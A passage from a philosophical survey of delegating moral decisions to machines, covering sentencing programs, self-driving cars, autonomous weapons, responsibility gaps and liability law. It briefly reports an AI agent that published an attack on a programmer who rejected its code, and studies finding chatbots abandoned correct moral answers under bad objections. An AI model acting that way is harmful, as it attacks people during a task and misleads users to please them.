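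Caring involves wanting to do the right thing and worrying about getting it wrong. Eggert believes some decisions should be difficult. If a mother can save only one of her two children, she suffers a real loss whichever she saves, and we would think something was wrong with her if the choice didn't trouble her.

Some tasks, such as sorting recycling, don't require moral receptiveness. Eggert thinks it matters most for judgements about justice, such as criminal sentences, and for decisions to infringe an innocent person's rights as the lesser evil. She doesn't settle exactly which decisions require it.

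Eggert argues that members of a just society may disagree about what makes a good life, but must be able to rely on one another to have a basic capacity to prefer justice to injustice. So when people can choose whether a new decision-maker will have this capacity, they owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. She thinks the same duty explains why we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, why parents must bring up their children to be capable of compassion and responsibility, and why some societies restrict home-schooling.

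The example of the judge is persuasive partly because a psychopath might hand down cruel sentences. To find out whether anything else is wrong, we have to keep the outcome the same. Suppose Peter and Simon commit nearly identical burglaries and have similar records, and three years in prison is the correct sentence for both. A judge reads Peter's file, listens to him and his victim, hesitates, and gives him three years. A computer program processes the same kind of information about Simon and also gives him three years, printing the same grounds.

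If a psychopath with a flawless record had sentenced Simon, many people would still feel uneasy, which gives Eggert some support. But this unease may be left over from the reasonable fear that a psychopath will eventually do something terrible.

The comparison with children is weaker. A child without a conscience grows up to be a neighbour, colleague and parent whom other people have to live with, whereas a sentencing program deals with people only by sentencing them. The comparison would be stronger if machines made a large share of a society's moral decisions, because people would then depend on the machines much as they depend on one another.

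Many people lack moral receptiveness too. Eggert accepts this, and says it only means that we shouldn't entrust serious moral decisions to every human being either. That is a reasonable answer for judges, whom governments can select carefully, but armies need large numbers of soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot soldier has to do better than the average human soldier, but doesn't have to be morally perfect. It draws on the US Army survey that Arkin used, in which soldiers also reported not knowing what counts as a war crime. So an army that rejects autonomous weapons because they lack receptiveness may not get receptive soldiers instead.

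Semler replies to a similar objection that human imperfection is very different from a machine's incapability, because people can respond to moral reasons even though they often fail to. But suppose Peter's judge had already sentenced 30 people that day, and gave him three years while thinking about her train home. She was capable of responding to moral reasons, but Peter got no benefit from that capacity. If the decision-maker must use the capacity, many ordinary human decisions do not meet the requirement. If having it is enough, it is still unclear why an unused capacity should matter to Peter.

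Perhaps it matters because Peter could have said something that made the judge understand what three years in prison would mean for him. Simon could give the program new facts, which might change his sentence, but he could not make it understand anything.

### Acting for the right reasons

In an earlier paper on weapons, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. According to *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), they complained that existing objections tended to depend on shortcomings that engineers might eventually fix. They put forward two objections of their own.

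One argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules that a computer could follow. Moral rules have exceptions, and recognising an exception takes sensitivity and imagination. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser point out that philosophers from rival schools agree on this, including the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions.

The objection that morality cannot be written down as rules is less convincing than it was in 2015. Modern systems learn from examples, so no one has to write down the rules they follow. Such a system might handle exceptions well even if nobody could state the rule. Purves and colleagues could still rely on their account of moral judgement, which includes perceiving facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, and perhaps experiences that feel a certain way. They hold that robots cannot have these capacities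 even in principle. That is a claim about minds, and it does not depend on whether anyone can write morality down.

Their other objection is that even if a weapon made decisions as good as a soldier's, it would not make them for the right reasons. Taking something as a reason requires an attitude such as a belief, and they argue that machines have no such attitudes. They ask us to consider soldiers who behave correctly for the wrong reasons or for none, such as a racist who fights within the rules of war but is glad to be killing people he hates, or a sociopath who is not moved by moral considerations at all. Most people would not want an army to deploy either of them, even if neither ever attacked the wrong target. A long tradition going back to Augustine also holds that a just war must be fought with the right intention.

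The racist isn't much like a machine, since his motives are bad and a machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) uses this difference to argue for autonomous weapons. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but they might not. A weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons may therefore be morally preferable to regular troops. On this view, the objection succeeds only if we compare the weapon with an idealised army.

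A sociopathic soldier is a closer match for an autonomous weapon. Purves and colleagues admit that every army ends up with a few sociopaths, because they are hard to screen out. But they distinguish accepting this from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight, and they think deploying autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy.

Landmines are a problem for this argument. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, including children. Suppose engineers invent a mine that can recognise soldiers and explodes only under them. Purves and colleagues concede that their argument supports an objection to the new mine but not to the old one, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They reply that the objection is pro tanto and that sparing civilians may outweigh it. This avoids the absurd conclusion that the new mine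 is worse overall, but it is still odd that a mine should be more objectionable in any respect because it spares children.

The same reply applies to autonomous weapons in general. Purves and colleagues believe there is a strong reason not to let these weapons make life-or-death decisions, however good the technology becomes. But they accept that this reason could be outweighed if the weapons made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers.

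### Bearing the moral weight

More recently, Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that respect for human dignity requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that will change another person's life. On this view, when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save a patient, the person affected deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life in particular and who tells them so.

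She bases this on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are moral agents, whatever they have achieved. On her view, respecting Simon in this way means seeing him as a moral equal in a vulnerable position. A court that used the same unbiased program for every defendant would treat them all alike but would not give any of them this respect. The respect would still be missing even if every sentence were correct and it were perfectly clear whom to hold accountable for mistakes.

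Susienka also objects that such programs judge people by statistics. She thinks Simon deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people who share his postcode. This objection is less persuasive, because human experts use statistics too. A doctor who recommends an operation relies on how earlier patients fared, and her patient would be foolish to want her to ignore that evidence. The objection is more justified when a program leaves out relevant facts about Simon that a judge would have considered, but then the program is also likely to make worse decisions.

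The program could propose a sentence for a judge to approve. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, since people who supervise such systems are often reluctant to overrule them. She gives the example of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. Its makers did not intend courts to rely on it alone, but she says courts frequently have. To bear the weight of the decision, the judge would have to endorse the sentence as her own, knowing what it means for Simon, and not just read out a result.

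Susienka writes about judges, doctors and citizens, and deliberately sets cars and weapons apart. Doctors have duties of care to their own patients, judges have duties to the defendants in their courtrooms, and both usually have time to think. Drivers have no such relationship with the strangers who cross their path, and soldiers have none with the enemy. Susienka's argument may support a right to a human decision in court, but it doesn't show that the town owes Martin a human driver.

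### Half a second to decide

A driver with half a second before a collision has no time to consider moral reasons. She brakes or swerves by reflex and may understand what she has done only afterward, so replacing that reflex with a machine does not take away a thoughtful moral decision.

The driver's receptiveness to moral reasons may have mattered a minute earlier, when she might have slowed down because she saw children near a school and thought about what could happen. A car can also drive slowly near schools, because engineers and legislators who care about children can make it do so. This suggests a general answer to the objection from moral receptiveness, which is that the people who designed the machine were receptive when they decided how it should behave, and the machine merely carries out their judgement, as a traffic light does.

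The answer works well when the designers can foresee the situation, as they can with most driving, but less well in unfamiliar situations. In February 2024, Google released an image generator whose engineers had added hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people. They had a good reason, since earlier systems had produced offensive stereotypes. But when users asked for German soldiers in 1943, the software drew a racially diverse group. Susienka reports that a Google executive later said the company had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. Anyone who understood the reason for the instruction would have seen that it did not apply, but the engineers, who did understand it, weren't there when the software drew the picture.

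A wrong picture does little damage, but a weapon that made the same kind of mistake could kill someone. For the same reason, even legislators who care a great deal about justice let judges decide sentences instead of setting one in advance for every possible burglary.

The designers' receptiveness to moral reasons therefore answers the objection for braking and keeping a safe distance, but not fully for decisions that depend on details nobody thought of in advance, which are common in courtrooms and on battlefields.

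### What does Simon lose?

If the reason against delegating a decision is a claim held by the person it affects, Simon should have a complaint that Peter does not, but it is hard to say what that complaint would be. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter much morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

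Semler tries to explain it with a similar pair of cases. Camilla, an executive, has to dismiss one of two employees. She can leave the choice to her assistant manager or an AI system. Either would choose the person she would have chosen and give equally good reasons. Fabiana loses her job. The assistant manager's choice is an action, and he could wrong Fabiana by making it badly. The AI system's output is only behaviour, so although it can harm her, it cannot wrong her. If Fabiana believes the system picked the wrong person, she can complain that Camilla used it, but not that anyone wronged her in making the choice.

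It may seem better to suffer a harm than to suffer the same harm and be wronged as well. Semler answers by comparing Fabiana with someone who loses her job because the whole company collapses. Nobody disrespects that person's rights. Camilla, however, has arranged things so that whoever picks Fabiana cannot violate her right to a fair decision, and so cannot respect it either. Similarly, if people stopped making promises, no one would break one, but everyone would lose the benefit of relying on another person's word.

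This argument assumes that only whoever makes the final choice can respect or violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision. But if people can infringe rights through machines, as seems plausible for the town's cars, Camilla can also respect Fabiana's right through one. She can test the system carefully, check its assessment of Fabiana, and refuse to use it if it is unfair. Semler would say that this misidentifies the wrong, since Fabiana's complaint is about losing her job and not about Camilla's choice of software. That may be true of a dismissal, because Fabiana also wanted somebody to judge her work fairly. It is less convincing in Martin's case, since his main complaint is about his death.

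Susienka's account explains Simon's loss better because it does not depend on any mistake. Simon got the right sentence, but nobody considered what it would do to him. Many people would recognise this as a real loss, just as they would rather hear a terrible diagnosis from a doctor than read it in an automated message.

But people can give up their own claims. Semler accepts that Fabiana might prefer the AI system, and holds that she, not Camilla, should decide. Susienka likewise grants that a defendant from a group that courts have treated unfairly might want an AI judge, and doesn't think anyone should stop him. If the program would give Simon three years and a prejudiced judge would give him five, he might well choose the program.

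The choice is easier still on the road. Most pedestrians would prefer a lower risk of being killed to a driver who could understand the tragedy of killing them. If the claim to a decision-maker receptive to moral reasons exists for their sake, it would be perverse to enforce it when it makes them more likely to die. The council cannot assume that everyone agrees, and cyclists whose risk goes up have no reason to. But residents whom the cars make safer have only weak grounds to complain that the cars cannot grasp moral reasons.

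### What happens to those who delegate?

Handing over such decisions might instead be wrong for reasons that concern the people who do it. Semler imagines a world in which AI systems have become so accurate that people leave all their moral decisions to them, and hardly anyone acts morally except by setting up the systems. Semler thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people took full responsibility for whatever the machines did, because moral action is valuable in itself. People would also lose their moral skills through lack of practice, and might become isolated from one another. Some decisions also should not be left to anyone else. Semler, for example, could not properly leave the choice of a partner's birthday present to another person, let alone a machine.

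Susienka makes a similar point about citizens. A judge who has to face one burglar after another and send each to prison may begin to doubt that prison is the right punishment. A program that applies the law correctly will never prompt that doubt. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to fail when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She argues that people who give up this responsibility also treat themselves as having less dignity than they have.

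Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, examines the use of language models to grade students' work and to end contracts in public administration. He finds that the software's design and the way institutions present it can hide how much judgement people have handed over. He argues that officials should use such a model only as a tool. They have to control the knowledge it draws on, judge independently, and be able to justify the result themselves. Otherwise, they risk abdicating their moral role. People may be more tempted to delegate to software than to human assistants. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants delegated a real moral decision more often when they could give it to an AI than to another person.

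On this reading, Peter's case differs only slightly from Simon's. Peter's judge got one more chance to practise her judgement, which whoever installed the program did not. The loss becomes serious only when the program handles thousands of cases and no one in the town still knows how to sentence a burglar.

Making moral decisions isn't always good for people. Semler discusses John Danaher's suggestion that it might be better to leave some tragic choices to machines, because a person who makes one carries a moral stain whatever she decides. Purves and colleagues also consider that a machine in a soldier's place would not suffer from having made a dreadful decision, but they do not think this counts in favour of weapons that feel nothing. They conclude that a society should send to war only people who are reasonably capable of making such decisions.

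This reason is also somewhat self-indulgent when lives are at stake. If a surgeon refused to use a safer robot because she wanted to preserve her skills and character, her patients would be right to object. The reason is much more persuasive for sentencing, where a town can keep its human judges without anyone dying as a result.

### Would the decisions be worse?

Perhaps moral receptiveness matters because decision-makers who lack it tend to decide badly. If so, Simon has no complaint, since his sentence was correct. But nobody can know beforehand that all of the program's sentences will be correct, and receptiveness gives us some reason to trust a judge with a case nobody foresaw.

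On this reading, a good enough record would answer the objection. Waymo's cars understand nothing about injury, but their injury rate is better evidence of how safely they drive than any argument about what they understand. There is no comparable record for autonomous weapons. For sentencing, it isn't clear what a record would measure. Researchers can count broken bones after a crash, but they have no independent count of unjust sentences to compare with a program's results. People therefore have to judge a sentence partly by the reasoning behind it, so whether the program can reason morally matters more for sentencing than it does for driving.

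Eggert wrote about narrow AI, and self-driving cars still fit her description. Language models are harder to classify because they can discuss almost any moral problem, often well. Semler examines to what extent they are morally receptive.

Semler finds that chatbots do perceive some moral features without anyone pointing them out, for example when they refuse to help with something harmful. This is an advance on older systems such as MedEthEx, a medical ethics program that considered only three duties and needed someone to enter the relevant information in a set form. But chatbots may not respond to these features *because* they are moral. Companies train them partly on people's rankings of possible answers, so they learn to produce answers people would rank highly. If the same people had preferred sexist answers, the chatbots would have learned to give those. Semler compares this to a man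 who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

Studies of AI models' moral reasoning have had mixed results. Researchers at Microsoft gave several models a test that psychologists use to measure people's moral development, which presents a dilemma and asks which of a list of considerations are most important. The researchers compared GPT-4's level to that of graduate students, and the other models scored about as well as an average adult. In another experiment, people rated a model's moral judgements as better than those written by humans. Semler replies that the training data probably contained many similar dilemmas, and that listing good reasons does not show that the model relied on them. Other studies found that models often abandoned correct answers when users raised bad objections, and that models' responses to moral and legal cases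 differed systematically from people's even when the two sets of responses looked similar overall.

All of these results date from 2023 and 2024, and models have since become far better at reasoning in several steps. Semler also cites failures at multiplying long numbers, which are now weak evidence of what the best models can do. The most important tests of moral reasoning involve unfamiliar cases and persistent pressure to give a wrong answer. If current models did well on them, it would be hard to deny that they can reason about moral problems, at least in the sense that matters for getting the answer right.

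Higher scores would not settle whether a model cares, because a model that cared about justice might give the same answers as one that only produced what its trainers liked. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from civilians and respond appropriately when people blamed it. Such a robot would be easier to correct, but it could change its behaviour after a reprimand without regretting what it did.

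Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, go further and deny that current AI systems are agents even in the basic sense that a bacterium is. A bacterium adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives its designers chose. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed on them.

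The fact that a machine's values came from outside does not show that it cannot grasp moral reasons, since everyone's values come from outside at first. Children learn right from wrong partly through praise and scolding, which resembles how companies train chatbots. But, as Semler points out, children later learn to reflect on moral principles for themselves and can reject what their parents taught them. To show that a model cared, researchers would need evidence that it had revised its values for moral reasons, against its training. Such a revision would be hard to identify, and engineers might well report it as a fault.

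### A machine that did care

Formosa and colleagues, like Semler, allow that a future machine could have at least some form of moral agency without being conscious. Semler imagines machines that recognise, understand and act on moral reasons but feel nothing, and asks whether we should mind if one of them decided in place of a person.

It depends on the decision. In one of Semler's examples, a mechanic must decide whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill. A machine that could weigh the customer's reasons properly would do as well as a human mechanic. In another, a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier called Eleanor on a mission that may kill her. Here Semler thinks the machine would fall short even if it reasoned perfectly, because the commander's relationship with Eleanor also matters.

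Such a machine could meet all of Eggert's requirements, as long as caring about a decision does not require feeling anything. If it sentenced Simon, her objection would no longer apply. Susienka's still would, because she thinks recognition respect depends on a vulnerability that people share, and the machine, unlike Peter's judge, has no freedom to lose.

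## Does it matter that nobody can answer for the harm?

If Peter's judge had taken a bribe to lengthen his sentence, a court could imprison her, and she could apologize to him. If a fault in the program had added two years to Simon's sentence, a court could not imprison the program, and the program could not apologize to him. This worry is older than modern AI. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), from the American Philosophical Association, opens with a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

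Often somebody behind the machine was careless, and people know whom to blame. The difficult cases are those where everyone behind it was careful, as in the town.

### Who should stand trial?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about such cases in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI system does it.

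The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. A system that learns from experience can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

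Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, because she knew that some might. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and he thinks it would be unfair to punish her for its choice.

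The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that matters morally. If we punished a machine and later found out that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong. No existing machine comes close to meeting this condition. Building one that did would defeat the purpose, since armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers' lives, and we would have to mourn this robot as we mourn a soldier.

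Child soldiers raise a similar problem. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control whom he shoots, but he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons is wrong depends on the moral premise that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Eggert calls the general form of this premise the Accountability Condition: using machines that harm people is permissible only if someone can be held accountable for the harm.

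Sparrow's main reason for the premise is respect. He thinks we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. His practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals, and armies that fear no prosecution will behave worse. He accepts that the occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, which he thinks is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

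The practical reason depends on the facts. If armies committed far fewer atrocities with autonomous weapons than with soldiers who face prosecution, that would count in favour of the weapons. The appeal to respect does not depend on the number of atrocities, but it is unclear that respect requires someone to blame. An army that tested a weapon for years, investigated every death and compensated the families would hardly be treating people like vermin, even if some deaths were nobody's fault. Nor does having someone to blame guarantee respect, since an army with a clear chain of command can still treat its victims with contempt.

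### Accidents and gaps

A death can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) uses a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible takes an action, no one else is fully responsible for that action, and a normal human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

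Whether a death in the town leaves a responsibility gap depends partly on whether a normal human driver would have been responsible for it. Suppose that Martin slipped off the kerb in front of the car, too late for anyone to stop. A human driver would not have been responsible either, so his death was an accident, like the 30 deaths under human driving that are nobody's fault. But suppose he was standing on a crossing in broad daylight and the software mistook him for a shadow. A human driver who ran him over there would probably have been at fault, so if the engineers could not have foreseen the error, his death leaves a gap. Many of the town's 40 deaths might leave such a gap, or hardly any.

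Sometimes an apparent responsibility gap is only a lack of information. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A lack of knowledge and a lack of control do need different remedies. Better records would help if one of five engineering teams was careless and investigators can't find out which, but they would only confirm the problem if nobody had enough control over the outcome to be responsible for it.

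### Finding someone to answer

Some philosophers think we can nearly always find a responsible person if we look more closely. Eggert calls one version of this the Fault View. On this view, an officer who knew that her weapon might kill the wrong people may have been reckless to use it, and one who did not know may have been negligent.

This does not cover every case, because taking a known risk is not always reckless. Surgeons do it every day. If the risk is small, well tested and worth taking, the officer has done nothing blameworthy. The comparison with drunk driving has the same limit. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he crashes, but we can trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink because that decision was a bad one. If the council was right to introduce the cars, tracing Martin's death back to its decision does not show that anyone was at fault.

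*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects an earlier step in Sparrow's argument, claiming it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. On this view, an autonomous weapon is better understood as a kind of social institution, whose apparent decisions are really the collective decisions of the people who programmed and deployed it. People already know how to criticise institutions, and no one thinks a harmful tax office is beyond human responsibility.

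Eggert suspects that both approaches underestimate how independently these machines act. Unlike institutions, machines also leave victims with nobody to question about the decision. Someone ruined by a tax office's mistake can usually find an official who handled the file and ask what he was thinking. Hundreds of people contributed to the software that killed Martin, but none of them ever considered his case.

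If no one is already responsible, perhaps someone could volunteer to be. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A defence minister might sign such an agreement before a war. Eggert considers a similar idea for ordinary users, who would accept responsibility for their self-driving cars much as they would sign a waiver.

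A volunteer can take on a duty to pay or to resign, but it is less clear that anyone can volunteer to be guilty. If a man offered to serve his brother's prison sentence, the brother would still have committed the crime, and the victims would have good reason to feel cheated. Eggert also asks why users should accept the burden. The usual answer is that those who benefit should bear it, but that principle normally applies to people who have benefited from an injustice, or to sharing out costs among people who are not liable. The expected benefit of the cars is that fewer people die, which may be what justifies using them, so it would be strange to make a woman answer for a death because she chose the safer car.

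In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor and part-time bioethicist, argues that every AI agent that acts in public should have a "human-of-record". This publicly named person would set the limits of what the agent may do, be able to switch it off at any time, and remain answerable even if it exceeded those limits. One of his reasons is an incident in which an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own.

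That explanation may have been true, but it was also convenient. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for when people obscure their own responsibility by getting a technology to act and letting it deter others from demanding an account. Naming a person with real power makes this much harder. But if the company names a junior employee who had no say in the design, that employee could end up as a scapegoat. The more the named person's responsibility depends on what she could control, the closer the proposal comes to the Fault View. She can fairly answer for limits that were too loose, but if no sensible limits would have prevented the harm, she has done nothing wrong, even though she accepted a duty to answer for it.

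### Payment without blame

Victims can receive compensation even when nobody is culpable. Eggert points out that a duty to compensate can arise from having caused the harm, having benefited from an injustice or belonging to a particular community. When a wrongdoer has died, the victims may still have claims that other people have to meet. Only punishment requires culpability, so responsibility gaps would not be much of a problem if compensation were all that mattered.

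Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the victim of a self-driving car crash can be compensated without finding out whose fault it was. Part 1 of the Act, *Automated vehicles*, makes the insurer liable for the damage whenever an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the vehicle is uninsured and exempt from needing insurance, the owner pays. The payment may be smaller if the victim was partly to blame. After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who is liable under existing law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018).

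Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, a person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. A company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", has to answer for how the car behaves, and regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. Such a company commits a crime if it falsifies or withholds important safety information, but a careful and honest company commits no crime if its car kills someone.

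The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if they were not negligent. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. But the manufacturer is not liable without a defect, and a car could be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect and still kill Martin. His family might then have a claim against an insurer under the British Act but not against the manufacturer under the directive.

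These laws show that a society can compensate victims without deciding who, if anyone, is to blame. They also give manufacturers and insurers a financial reason to prevent crashes. But a company that can predict its payments may come to treat deaths as a running cost, which is one reason people want something besides money.

### What money leaves undone

*Neglecting others and making it up to them* describes the traditional view, dating back to Aristotle, that correcting a wrong means repairing the damage so that the victim is roughly as well off as if the wrong had never happened. No payment can do this for Martin. Even where full repair is possible, it can leave something out. If a colleague deliberately smashes a woman's laptop and then sends her an identical one without a word, she will still expect an apology.

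To apologise, the colleague must admit that he wronged her and regret it. A self-driving car can't do that, and a company that was not at fault can offer condolences but can't honestly admit fault. But if the council infringed Martin's right by putting the cars on his street, even justifiably, it can tell his sister something that would mean more than a letter from an insurer, namely that it knew the cars would kill somebody, chose them anyway, and owes her an explanation.

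Blameless human drivers can also respond to a death in a way that a machine can't. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse about it than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. He may want to speak to the parents, and they may want to hear from him. Replacing human drivers takes away this response after blameless deaths as well as culpable ones.

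*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) collects several theories of what blame is for. One is that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, so that he understands the wrong as his victim does. Another is that blame protests against the attitude his action expressed, for example that the victim did not matter. Blame may also teach people to notice moral reasons they have overlooked.

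On most of these theories, there is no reason to blame a careful engineer whose car kills Martin. She did not treat him as if he didn't matter, and she did no wrong that she needs to understand, so the absence of blame leaves no need unmet. The relatives of the surrendering soldiers, however, see what looks like an atrocity committed for reasons. They want to protest against someone who thought those reasons were good enough, but nobody did, so their need for blame does seem to go unmet.

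Punishment is partly meant to prevent further crimes, and engineers can correct faulty software more reliably than prisons reform drunk drivers. But many people also want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which the public wants someone to punish but nobody is a suitable target under the law. People might then lose trust in the law, and might also punish someone who does not deserve it.

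People might blame the car itself. In a survey that The Experimental Philosophy Blog published in 2025, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories gave 420 people in Germany a story about a driving situation in which either a pedestrian or the driver would die. When a person was driving, 58 per cent called the driver morally responsible, compared with 44 per cent who called the car morally responsible when it drove itself. The researchers asked only about the car or the driver, so participants could not blame the manufacturer instead, and some may have meant only that the car caused the death. Still, many did not seem to find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. Blaming a car would satisfy people's anger, but it would not produce remorse, an apology or a safer car.

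Gogoshin rejects retribution altogether. She argues that blame and punishment do a good deal of harm, that their real value lies in the responsible behaviour they encourage, and that AI does not threaten this. Her view will appeal to anyone who already doubts that people deserve to suffer for their wrongs, but not to others. Oimann and Tollon (2025) suggest in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the dispute about machines continues an older one about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility.

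### Would a gap be so bad?

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks we need not worry much about them. The most obvious worry is that nobody will try to prevent harm if nobody can be blamed for it. Königs replies that a gap can arise only when nobody caused the harm through carelessness or malice. Engineers can still be blamed for carelessness, however autonomous their machine is, so they still have a reason to take care.

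Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that it is contradictory to say a responsibility gap exists but is not a problem, just as it would be to say that of a calamity. He reasons that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to. This argument relies too heavily on the meaning of a term. Failing to find a murderer is bad because someone is guilty. When a careful person's machine kills someone, there may be nobody who deserves blame, and then blaming someone would be worse than blaming nobody.

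Champagne's other objection is better. He argues that Königs underestimates autonomy, because engineers cannot foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. He compares such a machine to a cartoon revolver from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that decide where to fly, and asks whether we would give one to the police. Presumably we would not, but if a police chief did issue these revolvers and a bullet killed a passer-by, the chief would clearly be to blame. The more unpredictable a dangerous machine is, the more reckless it is to release it. Gaps are therefore most likely with machines that, like the town's cars, are predictable enough to use responsibly but can still make an unexpected mistake.

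Some philosophers think responsibility gaps can be good. Danaher would leave some tragic choices to machines, but he argues that this helps only if people do not insist on tracing responsibility back to somebody. Suppose hospital managers must divide money between treatments, knowing that some patients will suffer whatever they choose. If they passed the decision to a committee, its members would bear the guilt, but a machine would not suffer from it. One might object that the managers are still responsible, since they chose the machine. Danaher answers that choosing a decision-maker is not the same as making the decision. For example, two farmers can be right to take a dispute to an arbitrator even if she then decides badly.

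That reply is somewhat persuasive when a choice is tragic, and Danaher restricts his argument to such cases. But few road deaths involve a tragic choice. When a car fails to detect Martin, nobody is choosing between his life and someone else's, so there is no agonising decision to spare anyone. When there is a choice to make, managers have an obvious motive to call it tragic even if it is only embarrassing. Danaher recognises this danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates the decision.

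Mainz and colleagues give a reason that applies more widely, which is that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid, where both make the same number of mistakes and wrongly turn away the same number of people. Although most of us would choose the officials so that someone is responsible for the mistakes, using the AI system would spare the officials that responsibility.

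Being to blame for harm is bad partly because of the guilt and punishment that follow, but the three philosophers think it is also bad in itself. They ask us to imagine that our daughter, Anna, has been in a fight with another girl, Dora, and both are on their way to hospital with the same injuries. One girl started the fight and the other defended herself, but the security footage is unusable and neither remembers anything. Nobody will ever know who started it, so nobody will be punished. Even so, we would hope, for Anna's sake, that she didn't start it.

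The example is convincing. It shows that the absence of a wrongdoer is not purely a loss, since with the town's cars, 70 people a year who would have killed somebody through their own fault no longer do. But this benefit goes to the people who would have done wrong. Someone whose application the government wrongly rejects gains nothing from the fact that no official is to blame, and she loses the chance of an apology. Mainz and colleagues claim only a pro tanto reason in favor of responsibility gaps, and accept that we should perhaps avoid most real ones all things considered.

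### The value of putting things right

Eggert argues that rectifying wrongs has moral value in itself, so our ability to do it is worth protecting. Accountability therefore matters for more than deterring harm or paying for it. She calls this the Rectificatory Imperative, and it gives us a pro tanto reason not to let machines do things that may transgress people's rights in ways nobody can adequately put right afterwards. She thinks compensation from an insurer does not remove this reason, because a world in which wrongdoers make amends is in better moral order than one in which the duty falls on whoever can pay.

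One objection is that this resembles the sale of indulgences, which medieval Christians bought hoping to escape punishment for their sins. If accountability is a condition for using dangerous machines, an army could apparently make harming people permissible by arranging to compensate them later. Eggert replies that being able to rectify a wrong does not make it any more permissible. It only makes the world better than it would be if the wrong went unaddressed, other things being equal.

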